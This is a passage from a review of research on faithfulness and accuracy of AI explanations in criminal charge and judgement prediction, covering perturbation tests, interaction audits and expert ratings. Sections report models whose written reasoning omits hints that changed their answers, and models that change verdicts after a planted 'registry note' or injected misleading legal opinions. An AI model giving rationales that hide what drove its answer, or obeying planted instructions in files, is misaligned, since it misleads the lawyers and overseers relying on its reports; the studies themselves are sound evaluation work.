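Every model scored at least 87 on prosecution, which is by far the most common outcome. Their scores for "not guilty" were much lower, even though they had only four options here, compared with about 200 in charge prediction. Lu and colleagues ran these tests between February and April 2026. Since then, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google Gemini 4. These models are considerably stronger in general and may well do better.

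For most models, insufficient evidence was the easiest kind of non-prosecution to predict, perhaps partly because they could see the procedural history. That history shows whether prosecutors sent the case back for further investigation, which they normally do before declining to prosecute for insufficient evidence. A model could infer from the history that the evidence was weak without weighing any of it.

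In discretionary non-prosecution, by contrast, every element is satisfied. In one case, a driver caused a fatal accident, surrendered, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini-3.1-Pro identified the crime and the surrender but treated the surrender only as a reason for a lighter sentence, whereas the prosecutors decided that no punishment was needed. No list of elements could have produced that decision, so an explanation would need a separate part covering whether to prosecute.

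Lu and colleagues tried several ways to improve the results. They tested two of these on 100 cases, 25 for each outcome, so those scores cannot be compared with the ones in the table.

More reasoning before the answer helped GPT-5.4 recognise "not guilty" cases, raising its F1 from 53.6 to 78.1 at the medium reasoning setting. But its score for discretionary cases fell from 44.8 to 37.8, and to 23.5 at the highest setting. Other models peaked at different settings.

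Adding legal definitions of the four outcomes to the prompt raised Claude-Opus-4.6's score on "not guilty" from 44.0 to 60.4, but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 84.6 to 74.0. Adding one worked example for each outcome improved the discretionary score of four of the five models. The best discretionary score under any of these prompts was 72.5.

They also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with a full reward for the correct outcome and a small one for a wrong answer in the right format. When 55% of the training cases had insufficient evidence, the model found 91% of such cases in the test, up from 24%. But only 8% of its "insufficient evidence" answers were right, down from 64%, as it had learned to give that answer far more often. Some of this was predictable, because the outcome was much rarer in the test than in training. Yet even a balanced training set lowered the F1 for "not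 guilty" from 32.7 to 19.7, while the scores for the other two kinds of non-prosecution rose. Because the reward depended on the outcome, identifying the missing element brought no extra reward.

### Missing elements and missing proof

Two of Gemini's errors on PDP-Bench show why an explanation must distinguish between facts that do not amount to a crime and evidence that does not prove the facts.

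A village officer invented records worth 47,550 yuan in land compensation. Gemini treated him as a state official, for whom the threshold for embezzlement was 30,000 yuan, and recommended prosecution. Without needing to doubt any of the facts, the prosecutors held that this particular work did not make him a state official. The rule for company employees therefore applied, with a threshold of 60,000 yuan, so his conduct was not a crime.

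In the other case, an official certified a sheep farm that did not meet the conditions for a subsidy, and his nephew received 100,000 yuan. The official was guilty if he meant to take the money unlawfully. He denied that intent, and he had never held or controlled the funds. After two rounds of further investigation did not settle the matter, the prosecutors dropped the case for insufficient evidence. Gemini identified the same evidence but treated the official's part in the application as conclusive proof of intent.

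The difference matters in practice because Chinese prosecutors can reopen a case dropped for lack of evidence if they find new evidence. New proof that the village officer took 47,550 yuan, however, would not change the outcome.

Much of the research does not clearly separate acquittals for lack of proof from acquittals where an element was legally absent. OBJECTION's South Korean dataset puts both under "offence not established", including acquittals for "lack of proof of crime". The program receives a description of the alleged facts but not the witness statements or test results behind them. If the description says that the defendant borrowed money with no intention of repaying it, the text satisfies the element of intent, and nothing in it shows that the court disbelieved the only witness. Some of the false guilty answers may therefore be accurate readings of the allegation. Some of the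 correct acquittals may also reflect a general tendency to reject charges, since Qwen with OBJECTION rejected the charge in 31% of the cases that ended in conviction.

In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested missing elements and missing support separately. For missing elements, they built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. The cases in each pair differ in one decisive condition, so the charge holds in only one of them. Two criminal-law students reviewed every pair, and a law professor settled their disagreements. For missing support, they wrote four versions of each of 270 other cases: the full facts, a shorter version that still supports the charge, a version missing an indispensable fact, and the bare allegation.

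After ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs, both models had F1 scores of about 99 on the first test, but on the second they labelled between 94% and 97% of the unsupported cases guilty. They had learned to detect an inserted fact that defeats the charge, but not the absence of a fact that the charge requires. Real files with weak evidence seldom contain a sentence stating that the evidence is weak.

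Wang and colleagues propose a more selective correction. They find changes to a model's internal activity that turn a wrong guilty answer into a right one, then adjust its weights to reproduce those changes while limiting the effect on cases where guilt is well supported. With Qwen3-8B, the false guilty rate was 8.4% on the pairs, but still 46% and 50% on the two sets of cases with varying support. OBJECTION had lower rates on those two sets, 15% and 21%, but it missed about a third of the supported cases, compared with about 14% for the new method. Wang and colleagues caution that they measure only whether the text supports the charge, not whether a witness is credible or whether the evidence meets a court's standard of proof.

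A better approach to missing information comes from *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado. Even with the relevant law and official guidance, four leading AI systems were right on average only 15% of the time on claims that lacked a necessary fact. They usually approved or refused the claim when they should have asked for more information. Prompts that told them to hold back from deciding also made them hesitate over clear claims.

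Afane and colleagues' solution is a checklist that the system must complete before it decides. It lists the legal requirements R and the facts F, then identifies the gap:

G = {r ∈ R : F does not adequately support r}

If no information is missing, the system decides the benefit claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names what is missing, which gives the reader something to act on. Its overall accuracy was 89%. Benefit claims are simpler than most criminal cases and have a lower standard of proof, but the method carries over easily.

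The table applies it to three variants of the handbag case, all without the baton, so that the only possible charge is forcible seizure.

| Change to the facts | State of the element | What the explanation should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The man mistook the bag for his wife's, which someone had just snatched | Intent is missing | The mistake, and the rule that he must mean to take another person's property |
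| Police stop a man who has no bag, and the woman saw only a dark jacket | His conduct is unproved | The evidence about who took the bag, the doubt it leaves, and what could resolve it, such as camera footage |
| The file does not give the value of the bag and its contents | The amount is unknown | A request for a valuation, and the threshold that it must reach |

In the first variant, the explanation can end with "no crime". In the second, it should say that the conduct would be a crime if this man did it, but that the file does not prove he did. A program can write that only if it receives the woman's statement and the record of the arrest. A summary that begins "the man pulled the bag from her shoulder" already presents it as fact that he did it.

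## Testing whether the prediction depends on the cited elements

Researchers test whether a program used the facts it cites by changing the text and checking whether the predicted charge changes. They have deleted the cited passages, altered a decisive fact or added misleading sentences. One group masked phrases in every possible combination.

### Keeping or removing the cited passages

The simplest tests apply to an extracted rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for it. Let m(x) be the probability that a program gives to its chosen charge after reading the full facts x, and let r be the passages it cites:

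comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that the program becomes much less confident without the passages, so they influenced its prediction. A sufficiency score near zero means that the passages alone make the program almost as confident as the full facts do, so a low score is better on this measure.

Suppose a program predicts robbery in the handbag case and cites only the baton and the man's remark about it.

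| What the program reads | Probability of robbery |
|---|---|
| The full facts | 0.90 |
| The facts without the cited passages | 0.25 |
| The cited passages alone | 0.60 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, so the prediction depends on the two passages. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, which suggests that the explanation is missing something. The missing element is the snatching of the bag, because carrying a baton is not robbery without it.

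A low comprehensiveness score is harder to interpret. If the police record mentions the baton twice and the program cites only the first mention, deleting that mention might lower the probability only to 0.88, even though the program relies heavily on the baton. Deletion also produces broken text unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower the program's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compared their scores with those for randomly chosen words. On film reviews, deleting the words with the highest attention weights lowered a program's confidence by 0.129 on average, against 0.058 for random words. Deleting words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates importance by repeatedly altering the input, lowered it by 0.187. However, the attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked as important, so the selection that people find more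 convincing may reflect the program's reasoning less accurately.

DeYoung and colleagues offered these scores as a start and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. They didn't apply them to programs whose predictor receives only the selected passages, because they regard such programs as faithful by design. Chao and colleagues' rewarder was of this kind, but their final program reads all the facts.

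Neither score measures legal correctness. A program that predicted theft because the time was 02:02, and cited the time, would do very well on both. The scores also treat the cited passages as one block, whereas criminal law requires each element to be met separately. A program could depend strongly on the passages about conduct, ignore those about mental state, and still have high comprehensiveness.

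### Three tests of older programs

In 2022, An and colleagues tested the elements one at a time on five now-obsolete programs, including BERT, Lawformer and the network with ten attributes. They added 462 innocent cases from prosecutors' decisions to CAIL2018 so that the programs could predict "innocent". Two law graduates labelled the sentences in the text of 685 cases with the elements they concerned.

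In the first test, called probing, An and colleagues froze each trained program, took the vector it had computed for each sentence, and trained a simple classifier to guess from the vector which elements the sentence concerned. If the classifier succeeds, the vector must contain that information. On robbery cases, the classifier reached an F1 of 60.9 with Lawformer's vectors, against 26.9 for random guessing. They concluded that the programs can identify elements.

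But a program may contain information that it doesn't use. In An and colleagues' comparison, a version of Lawformer that had never learned to predict charges did slightly better, at 63.6, though it could not have been using the elements to choose a charge. As they point out, the ordinary meaning of words is often enough to identify an element, since a phrase about a car crash plainly describes conduct. Probing can show that a program lacks the information it would need, but doing well on the test is weak evidence that its predictions depend on the elements.

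In the second test, An and colleagues took 200 cases for each of three pairs of easily confused charges and added a detail that should change the charge. They used a common and an uncommon version of each detail to check whether a program applied the rule or only recognized typical phrases. The table shows how often three of the programs kept the original charge, so lower figures are better.

| Original charge and added detail | Correct new charge | BERT | Lawformer | Ten-attribute network |
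|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcible seizure, armed with a knife | Robbery | 14.5% | 48.0% | 91.0% |
| Forcible seizure, armed with a baton | Robbery | 88.0% | 84.0% | 93.5% |
| Theft, hurting pursuers with a switchblade | Robbery | 26.0% | 33.5% | 83.5% |
| Theft, spraying guards with pepper | Robbery | 88.0% | 59.5% | 87.5% |
| Traffic accident, on a road closed for construction | Negligent homicide | 79.5% | 97.5% | 84.0% |
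| Traffic accident, on a road with a sewer under repair | Negligent homicide | 96.0% | 98.0% | 87.5% |

BERT nearly always responded to the knife but rarely to the baton. An and colleagues infer that it had learned a common textual association between knives and robbery rather than the rule about weapons. The ten-attribute network hardly responded to either, which is unsurprising because none of its attributes records a weapon.

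The law complicates the comparison a little. The added words don't include the man's reason for carrying the baton, so "forcible seizure" may be the right answer in some of those cases. The pepper spray is also open to argument, because minor force used to escape does not always turn a theft into robbery. BERT's predictions probably didn't depend on such fine distinctions, though. The closed road is less debatable because it was not open to public traffic, yet BERT and Lawformer still predicted "traffic accident" in 79.5% and 97.5% of those cases.

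In the third test, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one element and checked whether the predicted charge stayed the same. Lawformer predicted the same charge in 92.4% of cases with the subject deleted, 88.0% with the mental state deleted, 84.1% with the object deleted and 71.2% with the conduct deleted. The probability it assigned to "innocent" rose, but seldom by enough to change the prediction. An and colleagues conclude that the programs' predictions are inconsistent with the presumption of innocence, under which a conviction requires all four elements.

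For the subject element, this conclusion is too strong. If an account omits the man's age, most readers would assume he was an adult. Readers also infer intent from conduct, as when a man pulls a bag from a stranger's shoulder and runs. An element can be present even if the account doesn't mention it, so the best answer would often be that information is missing, which these programs could not give. The figure for conduct is harder to excuse, because a text that describes no act gives no basis for a charge, unless the remaining sentences reveal the act, for example by mentioning that police returned the stolen phone.

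Altering a fact avoids this difficulty because the new text has a definite correct answer. *JPO* includes a current version of this test, but its edits involved matters for which the law sets explicit thresholds. A model could handle all of these edits correctly and still fail to recognize an unusual weapon.

### Adding misleading material

If a program relies on the elements, its prediction also should not change when someone adds material that has no bearing on them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, tested five language models this way. Each question gave the facts of a Chinese case and four possible charges, the correct one and three similar ones. The researchers then made what they call knowledge-injection attacks on each stage of the legal syllogism, using the wrong articles of law against the major premise, changes to the facts against the minor premise, and other people's opinions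 against the conclusion.

The table gives the smallest and largest falls in accuracy among the five models on 3,323 cases. The falls are relative, so a drop from 67.9% to 37.9% counts as a 44.18% fall.

| Addition or change | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing legal terms with legal synonyms | 5.42% | 9.72% |
| Articles on a similar offence | 2.94% | 30.63% |
| Elements of a similar offence, summarised from the law | 11.18% | 36.67% |
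| A statement that the offender had earlier committed a similar offence | 1.64% | 36.38% |
| A pupil's opinion that this was a similar offence | 8.49% | 37.70% |
| A judge's opinion that this was a similar offence | 19.31% | 44.18% |

By contrast, adding a sentence about fine weather had almost no effect, so the models were not reacting to just any extra words. They were most vulnerable to legal content that pointed to the wrong charge.

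The falls do not all indicate the same fault. Hu and colleagues placed the elements of the similar offence at the end of the case facts, where a model might reasonably read them as further facts. A judge's opinion is also useful evidence for someone trying to forecast a verdict, although it can't justify one. The pupil's opinion is useless for both purposes, yet it cost LLaMA3 more than a third of its accuracy. For Farui, a model specialised in law, the fall was 12.49% with the pupil and 34.63% with the judge, so the speaker's apparent authority mattered as well. (The paper's list of inserted sentences seems to swap the labels for judges and lawyers, but a lawyer's opinion had large effects too.)

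Hu and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step through the four elements, as many element-based explanations claim to do, but this barely helped. In the test with the elements of a similar offence, LLaMA3's fall shrank from 36.67% to 33.72%, but Farui's grew from 12.13% to 15.14%. Supplying the most relevant article of the code worked better for most models and cut LLaMA3's fall to 12.59%. A prompt that names the four elements therefore does not ensure that the answer depends on them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are much stronger, so the size of these effects is probably out of date.

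### An audit of joint effects

Deleting one passage at a time can miss facts that matter only together, such as the snatching and the baton. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, measured such combinations in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their audit has five steps:

1. Two senior lawyers choose ten informative phrases in a case.
2. A program masks the phrases in every possible combination, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the text.
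3. For each version, the researchers record a score v, which rises with the probability that the model will name the charge under study.
4. They split these scores into the effects of single phrases and of groups of phrases.
5. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers mark each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden, and the majority decides. Forbidden phrases are those that should not influence the judgment, such as another person's acts.

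There are two kinds of effect. An AND effect appears only when all the phrases in a group are present, and an OR effect appears when any of them is. For a group S, the AND effect is:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Two phrases from the handbag case show how this works. Suppose that the score for robbery is 0 with both phrases masked, 1.0 with only "pulls the bag", 0.5 with only "a baton" and 3.0 with both. For simplicity, treat the whole score as AND effects. The joint effect of the two phrases is then:

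I(bag, baton) = 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5

Together, the two phrases add 1.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. The three effects, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, sum to the full score of 3.0.

An OR effect measures overlap. If the text mentions the baton twice, and either mention alone raises the score by 2.0 while both together also raise it by 2.0, the overlap is 2.0 + 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. In the real audit, an algorithm divides each score between the two kinds of effect to explain the scores with as few large effects as possible.

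An AND effect counts as reliable if its group includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR effect counts as reliable in proportion to the share of relevant phrases in its group. The final measure is:

reliable share = total size of reliable effects / total size of all effects

If the baton belongs to the man, both phrases in the example are relevant and the reliable share is 100%. If it belongs to a passer-by, "a baton" is forbidden, so only the 1.0 from "pulls the bag" is reliable and the share falls to 1.0 / 3.0, or 33%.

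Chen and colleagues applied the audit to 100 cases from each of five collections, including CAIL2018. They report that over half of the effects were unreliable, even though the models' answers often looked correct. Models trained specifically on law had the same problem as general-purpose models.

In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. Asked about Andy, SaulLM, a model trained on English-language legal texts, answered "assault", and the Chinese model BAI-Law answered "intentional injury". Chen and colleagues accept both answers as correct, but the reliable share was only 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. In SaulLM, "with a shovel" raised the score for assault by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both describe what Bob did.

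These figures probably overstate the fault. Bob's use of the shovel helps to show that Andy did not kill Charlie, so a careful reader would also be more confident after reading about it that Andy committed only assault. The rule doesn't allow for facts about one person that clear another. If the two men had acted together, Andy might even be legally responsible for Bob's blows, and three of the 16 annotators marked "hit" as relevant to him. The measure also adds up the sizes of effects regardless of their direction. The shovel and the death nearly cancel each other in the final score, but together they add 1.97 to the unreliable total. Chen and colleagues found that such cancellation was common and took it as a sign of noise.

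In another respect the rule is lenient, as their case about a victim's occupation shows. Two men with a knife robbed Andy on his way home from work. SaulLM answered "robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. Robbery does not depend on the victim's job, so the last two answers are wrong. Yet the reliable share was higher for the volunteer (84.0%) than for the judge (81.4%). One reason is that a group such as the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" counts as reliable because one phrase in it is relevant. Changing the occupation and comparing the answers revealed more than the measure did. On the same facts, BAI-Law answered "robbery" for all five occupations.

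Chen and colleagues prove that the effects reproduce the model's score on every masked version of the text. This proof gives their method limited support, because the formula has at least as many adjustable effects as there are scores to match. Better evidence is that only about 0.5% of the effects were large, so a short list of phrases and combinations largely accounts for the scores. Even so, a list that reproduces a model's scores does not necessarily describe how the model computes them.

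The audit can also handle only about ten phrases per case, because the number of versions doubles with each extra phrase. The lawyers chose simple, uncontroversial cases, and for the case studies the researchers condensed the facts and sometimes added irrelevant words to see whether the models would use them. The prompt for those studies ended with "The specific charge is", so the models answered without writing out any reasoning first. The audit is good evidence that small models can reach correct charges partly by relying on irrelevant facts, but it cannot show how often a large reasoning model does so.

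### Naming a law and relying on it

Written rationales cite laws as well as facts, and the same kind of test applies. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts fixed and changed the law. For example, in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they asked the models whether the facts violated Article 8 of the Convention, on private and family life, and then asked the same about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. They tested seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 30 cases for each pair of laws.

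When told to name the law they relied on, the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but they changed their verdicts much less often. For the two articles above, six of the models changed their verdict in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, and the largest model in 40.0%.

Some of these unchanged verdicts may be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither, so Sadhu and colleagues also looked at cases where the correct answers differ. For confidentiality agreements, they had 12 such cases per model, and the verdict changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. A perfect model would have changed its verdict every time, but ordinary mistakes could account for the lower rates. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, its two answers will differ in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of such cases. The experiment therefore shows that naming the right law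 is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it, but it does not show that the models did not use the law.

In another test, they replaced the name of a precedent in American judgments with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text unchanged. The answer changed in at most 21.7% of cases. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the text often still contained the reasoning for which the court had cited the precedent, and a lawyer might well give the same answer without knowing the case's name.

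They also added a false "registry note" to the facts, telling the model to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but half of the sample were real violations, so many of those verdicts would have been the same without the note. The note changed the model's earlier verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. That is still far too often for a system that reads files from interested parties, and a reader could not detect the note's influence from a fluent paragraph about the correct article.

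### Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

Many current models are reasoning models, which write out a long passage of working before they answer. It is tempting to treat that passage as a record of how the model decided. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version. The researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the wrong answer, they count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

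acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

A model that switched in 40 cases and acknowledged the hint in 10 would score 25%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in a similar test. Both models usually justified the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. The same paper describes models that made an error in a written step and then reached the right answer without correcting the error in the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models admitted using a hint less than 20% of the time, though it adds that they are more faithful than models without reasoning training.

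Models also leave important factors out of their reasoning when no artificial hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which leading models sometimes answered "yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?", with an argument for each. Its own experiments changed details of ordinary prompts and found cases where a model's reasoning never mentioned an important part of its decision.

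*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's explanation of one answer generally helps others predict what it will answer when the facts change. Only about 7% of the explanations from leading models were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong, compared with about 15% for very small models. A useful explanation can still omit something that influenced the answer. For example, a rationale that cites the baton may correctly suggest that the model would answer "forcible seizure" if there were no baton, but leave out that an officer's opinion in the file also influenced the charge.

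How much the written reasoning affects the prediction seems to depend on the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed. In a plain case of theft, a model may arrive at the charge immediately and write the analysis of elements afterwards. It is more likely to need the written steps when it has to add up several thefts and compare the total with a threshold.

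Even text that a model needs may not explain its answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person needs these words to solve the problem, but they need not record every calculation, and they may mean something different to the person than to an onlooker. So even if the predictions in *JPO* depend on the traces, a lawyer can't assume that a trace contains all the reasons for the charge.

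One possible remedy is to have the model record the evidence before it sees anything that might sway it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that when models compared pairs of summaries, irrelevant labels shifted both their verdicts and their explanations. The models became much steadier when they first had to write notes with quotations, could not edit them afterwards, and scored the summaries from the notes alone. In a criminal case, a model could list the facts for each element before it sees the charge that the police propose. Tapwal and colleagues did not test legal cases, so it is unknown whether this would work as well there.

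It is also unclear how far the findings on omitted reasons apply to the newest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so their acknowledgement rates may not hold for models released in late 2026. However, both small and leading models have omitted reasons, so greater ability may not have removed the problem.

None of these studies applied the hint test to criminal charges, but it would be easy to do. A researcher could give a reasoning model the handbag case several times as written, then again with a note that a judge considers it forcible seizure. Suppose the model consistently answers "robbery" without the note but switches to "forcible seizure" when the note is added, and its new rationale is that the man never drew the baton. The note must then have influenced the charge, so a rationale that leaves out the judge's view is unfaithful, even if it covers all four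 elements carefully.

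## Comparing explanations with expert judgement

A faithful explanation can still be wrong in law, for example when it accurately shows that a program treated the pull on the strap as violence. Researchers cannot find such errors by deleting or altering passages, so they also compare explanations with lawyers' judgement or a cheaper substitute.

### What to ask an expert

| Task | What it measures | What it can miss |
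|---|---|---|
| Mark the decisive facts in the case | Whether the program and the expert choose the same facts | Whether the program drew the right conclusion from them |
| Rate a finished explanation | How acceptable the expert finds it | Errors that fluent writing hides |
| Find the errors in an explanation | Whether its rules, facts and inferences hold in law | Errors that the expert overlooks |

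It is best for experts to mark sentences before they see the program's answer, because the answer could influence what they notice. There can be several good selections, so a program that chooses different sentences from the expert isn't necessarily wrong.

Rating is quicker, but it is hard to tell from a single number why the expert chose it. A lawyer who gives an explanation four out of five may have noticed a missing rule or just a clumsy sentence. Having experts find errors takes longest but gives developers the most information. Researchers can also plant errors themselves and count how many the expert overlooks.

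The results also depend on what else the expert reads. An expert who has seen the court's judgment can spot omissions more easily, but may mark down a good reason because the court gave a different one.

### One changed word

Lawyers' time is expensive, so many researchers instead calculate how closely an explanation matches the wording of a court or an expert. A common measure is ROUGE-L. Let L be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Then:

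P = L / words in the explanation

R = L / words in the reference text

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the court in the handbag case wrote "He carried the baton in order to commit a crime". This sentence and the two explanations below have ten words each, so P and R are equal for each explanation.

| Explanation | L | ROUGE-L | Charge it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| He carried the baton in order to prevent a crime | 9 | 0.9 | Forcible seizure |
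| The baton was there to help him snatch the bag | 3 | 0.3 | Robbery |

The first explanation gets the decisive point backwards, yet it scores three times as high as the second, which is correct. In a 100-word paragraph, the same one-word error would lower a perfect score only to 0.99.

Other measures compare vectors that represent the meaning of the words. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *ChJGBench* that these can also miss decisive errors, and that a judgment with the right format but the wrong charge may still score highly.

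### Ten human rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested whether lawyers accept extracted rationales that do well on tests of faithfulness. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model from 2020, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They first had to build a new dataset, because in one earlier collection only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation.

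Two methods extracted the passages behind each prediction. MaRC learns which words it can mask without changing the prediction. ISR scores the words in several ways, such as by attention weights or LIME, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

The comparison with experts covered ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life:

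1. Expert A read the facts, knowing which right was at issue and that the court had found a violation, and selected the passages that supported this outcome.
2. MaRC and ISR selected passages from the same cases.
3. Expert B read the 30 sets of passages without the rest of the facts. For each set, the expert decided whether it supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one.

The table also gives normalised scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Unlike in the version described earlier, higher is better for both.

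| Source of the passages | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Neither supportive nor sufficient, according to expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | not rated |
| Expert A | not measured | not measured | 2 of 10 |

MaRC had the best scores of all the methods tested, but expert B still rejected most of its explanations. These scores are not very surprising, because MaRC searches for passages that are sufficient and comprehensive for the model, without requiring them to make sense to a person.

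Many of the extracted passages were fragments, such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28", and the methods often cut a sentence off just before its key fact. In a case about two children whose mother had taken them from Spain to Hungary, expert A copied out whole sentences about the marriage, the children's home and the court order for their return. MaRC's extract for the same case goes straight from "a hungarian" to "ibiza alone". Expert B commented on one set from ISR: "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

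The problem was fragmentation, not length. Over the ten cases, MaRC selected 5,183 tokens (words or parts of words) in 168 pieces, while expert A selected 3,959 tokens in 91 pieces. Expert A also kept the order of events, which matters in fair-trial cases, where the violation may lie in how long the proceedings took.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the explanations are bad, because the model may have relied on a relevant sentence even where the method extracted only half of it, and expert B was told to take the passages largely at face value. The experiment shows that these explanations are of little use to a lawyer, but not how much of the problem comes from the model and how much from the extraction.

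Ten cases are also too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely. If they were a random sample, seven rejections would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The comparison with expert A is more informative because it uses the same cases. In five of them, expert B accepted expert A's passages and rejected MaRC's, and the reverse never happened. The difference between MaRC and ISR is only two cases and could easily be due to chance. All these results depend on one person's verdicts, although four legal experts had developed the guidelines on twelve pilot cases.

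These rejection rates do not carry over to criminal charges, because the model only had to predict whether there was a violation, while a charge prediction program chooses among many offences with separate elements. But in criminal cases too, good faithfulness scores do not make an explanation acceptable to a lawyer. Broken passages could do even more harm there, since half a sentence can hold an entire element. If a method extracted "he brought it" from the handbag case and dropped "in case anyone tried to stop him", the explanation would lose the fact that makes the baton a weapon.

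### Ratings of Indian explanations

Written rationales avoid the problem of broken fragments, and lawyers have generally rated them higher. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024) introduced two ratings for explanations of predicted outcomes in appeals to the Supreme Court of India. Clarity measures how coherent and understandable the reasoning is, and linking measures how well it leads to the predicted outcome. Three legal experts rated 25 explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now long-obsolete model, from 1 to 5. When the model had only the facts, the averages were 3.13 for clarity and 3.66 for linking. They rose to 3.73 and 4.27 when it also had statutes, precedents, the lower court's ruling and the lawyers' arguments, and was prompted to think step by step.

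Neither rating measures whether an explanation gets the law right. The invented rationale that the man with the handbag committed only forcible seizure because he never drew the baton is wrong, but it would deserve high marks on both.

In *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025), the small model Llama-3.1-8B predicted whether appeals would succeed and explained why, using seven different combinations of information. Experts rated the explanations from 1 to 10, considering factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness. GPT-4o-mini also rated them out of 10. The table shows five of the combinations for one part of the data, with GPT-4o-mini's ratings in the third column.

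| What the model received | ROUGE-L | Rating by GPT-4o-mini | Rating by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the judgment and statutes | 0.17 | 4.21 | 5.5 |
| Summary of the judgment | 0.16 | 4.17 | 5.2 |
| Summary of the judgment and precedents | 0.16 | 3.45 | 4.6 |
| Facts only | 0.16 | 3.53 | 4.5 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 0.16 | 2.97 | 3.9 |

The experts' ratings ranged from 3.9 to 5.5 while ROUGE-L hardly changed, so overlap with the wording of the judgments was almost no help in predicting which explanations lawyers would prefer. The ratings are mediocre, and the higher ones are probably too generous. The prompt for the summaries asked for the court's ruling and its grounds, so a model given those summaries may have had part of the answer. The experts gave a rating of 4.5 when the model had only the facts, and adding statutes and precedents lowered this to 3.9.

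These two studies concern the outcome of appeals. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is closer to charge prediction. It covers 1,623 Indian cases on seven sections of the Indian Penal Code: rioting, destroying evidence, murder, rape, cheating, cruelty to a wife and criminal intimidation. For each section, two legal experts marked the passages that showed why it applied, 7,450 in total. The dataset includes only cases in which the court had upheld the section, so it has no examples of a missing element.

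Four language models then predicted the sections and explained their predictions. Legal experts rated each explanation from 0 to 4 for how well it supported the predicted section.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Average expert rating | Explanations rated 4 | Explanations rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 3.91 | 47 of 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 3.83 | 46 of 49 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.14 | 3.51 | 43 of 49 | 6 |
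| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.21 | 3.16 | 38 of 49 | 10 |

Llama ranked second on overlap but last in the experts' ratings. Its low average rating comes from ten zeros, some of them for cases in which it produced no explanation. Its other 39 explanations average 3.97, slightly above GPT-4's average. The experts' averages therefore mostly reflect how often each model failed completely, and are weak evidence of which model reasons best when it does give an explanation.

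Some of the top ratings are also hard to understand. One explanation for the section on destroying evidence received a 4, although it only describes claimants' request for 12% additional compensation under a land acquisition law. "The doctor opined that Asha was possibly raped" also received a 4 for the section on rape, but it does not identify an offender and leaves open whether the act took place. Rating whether an explanation supports a section does not prompt the expert to go through the section's elements.

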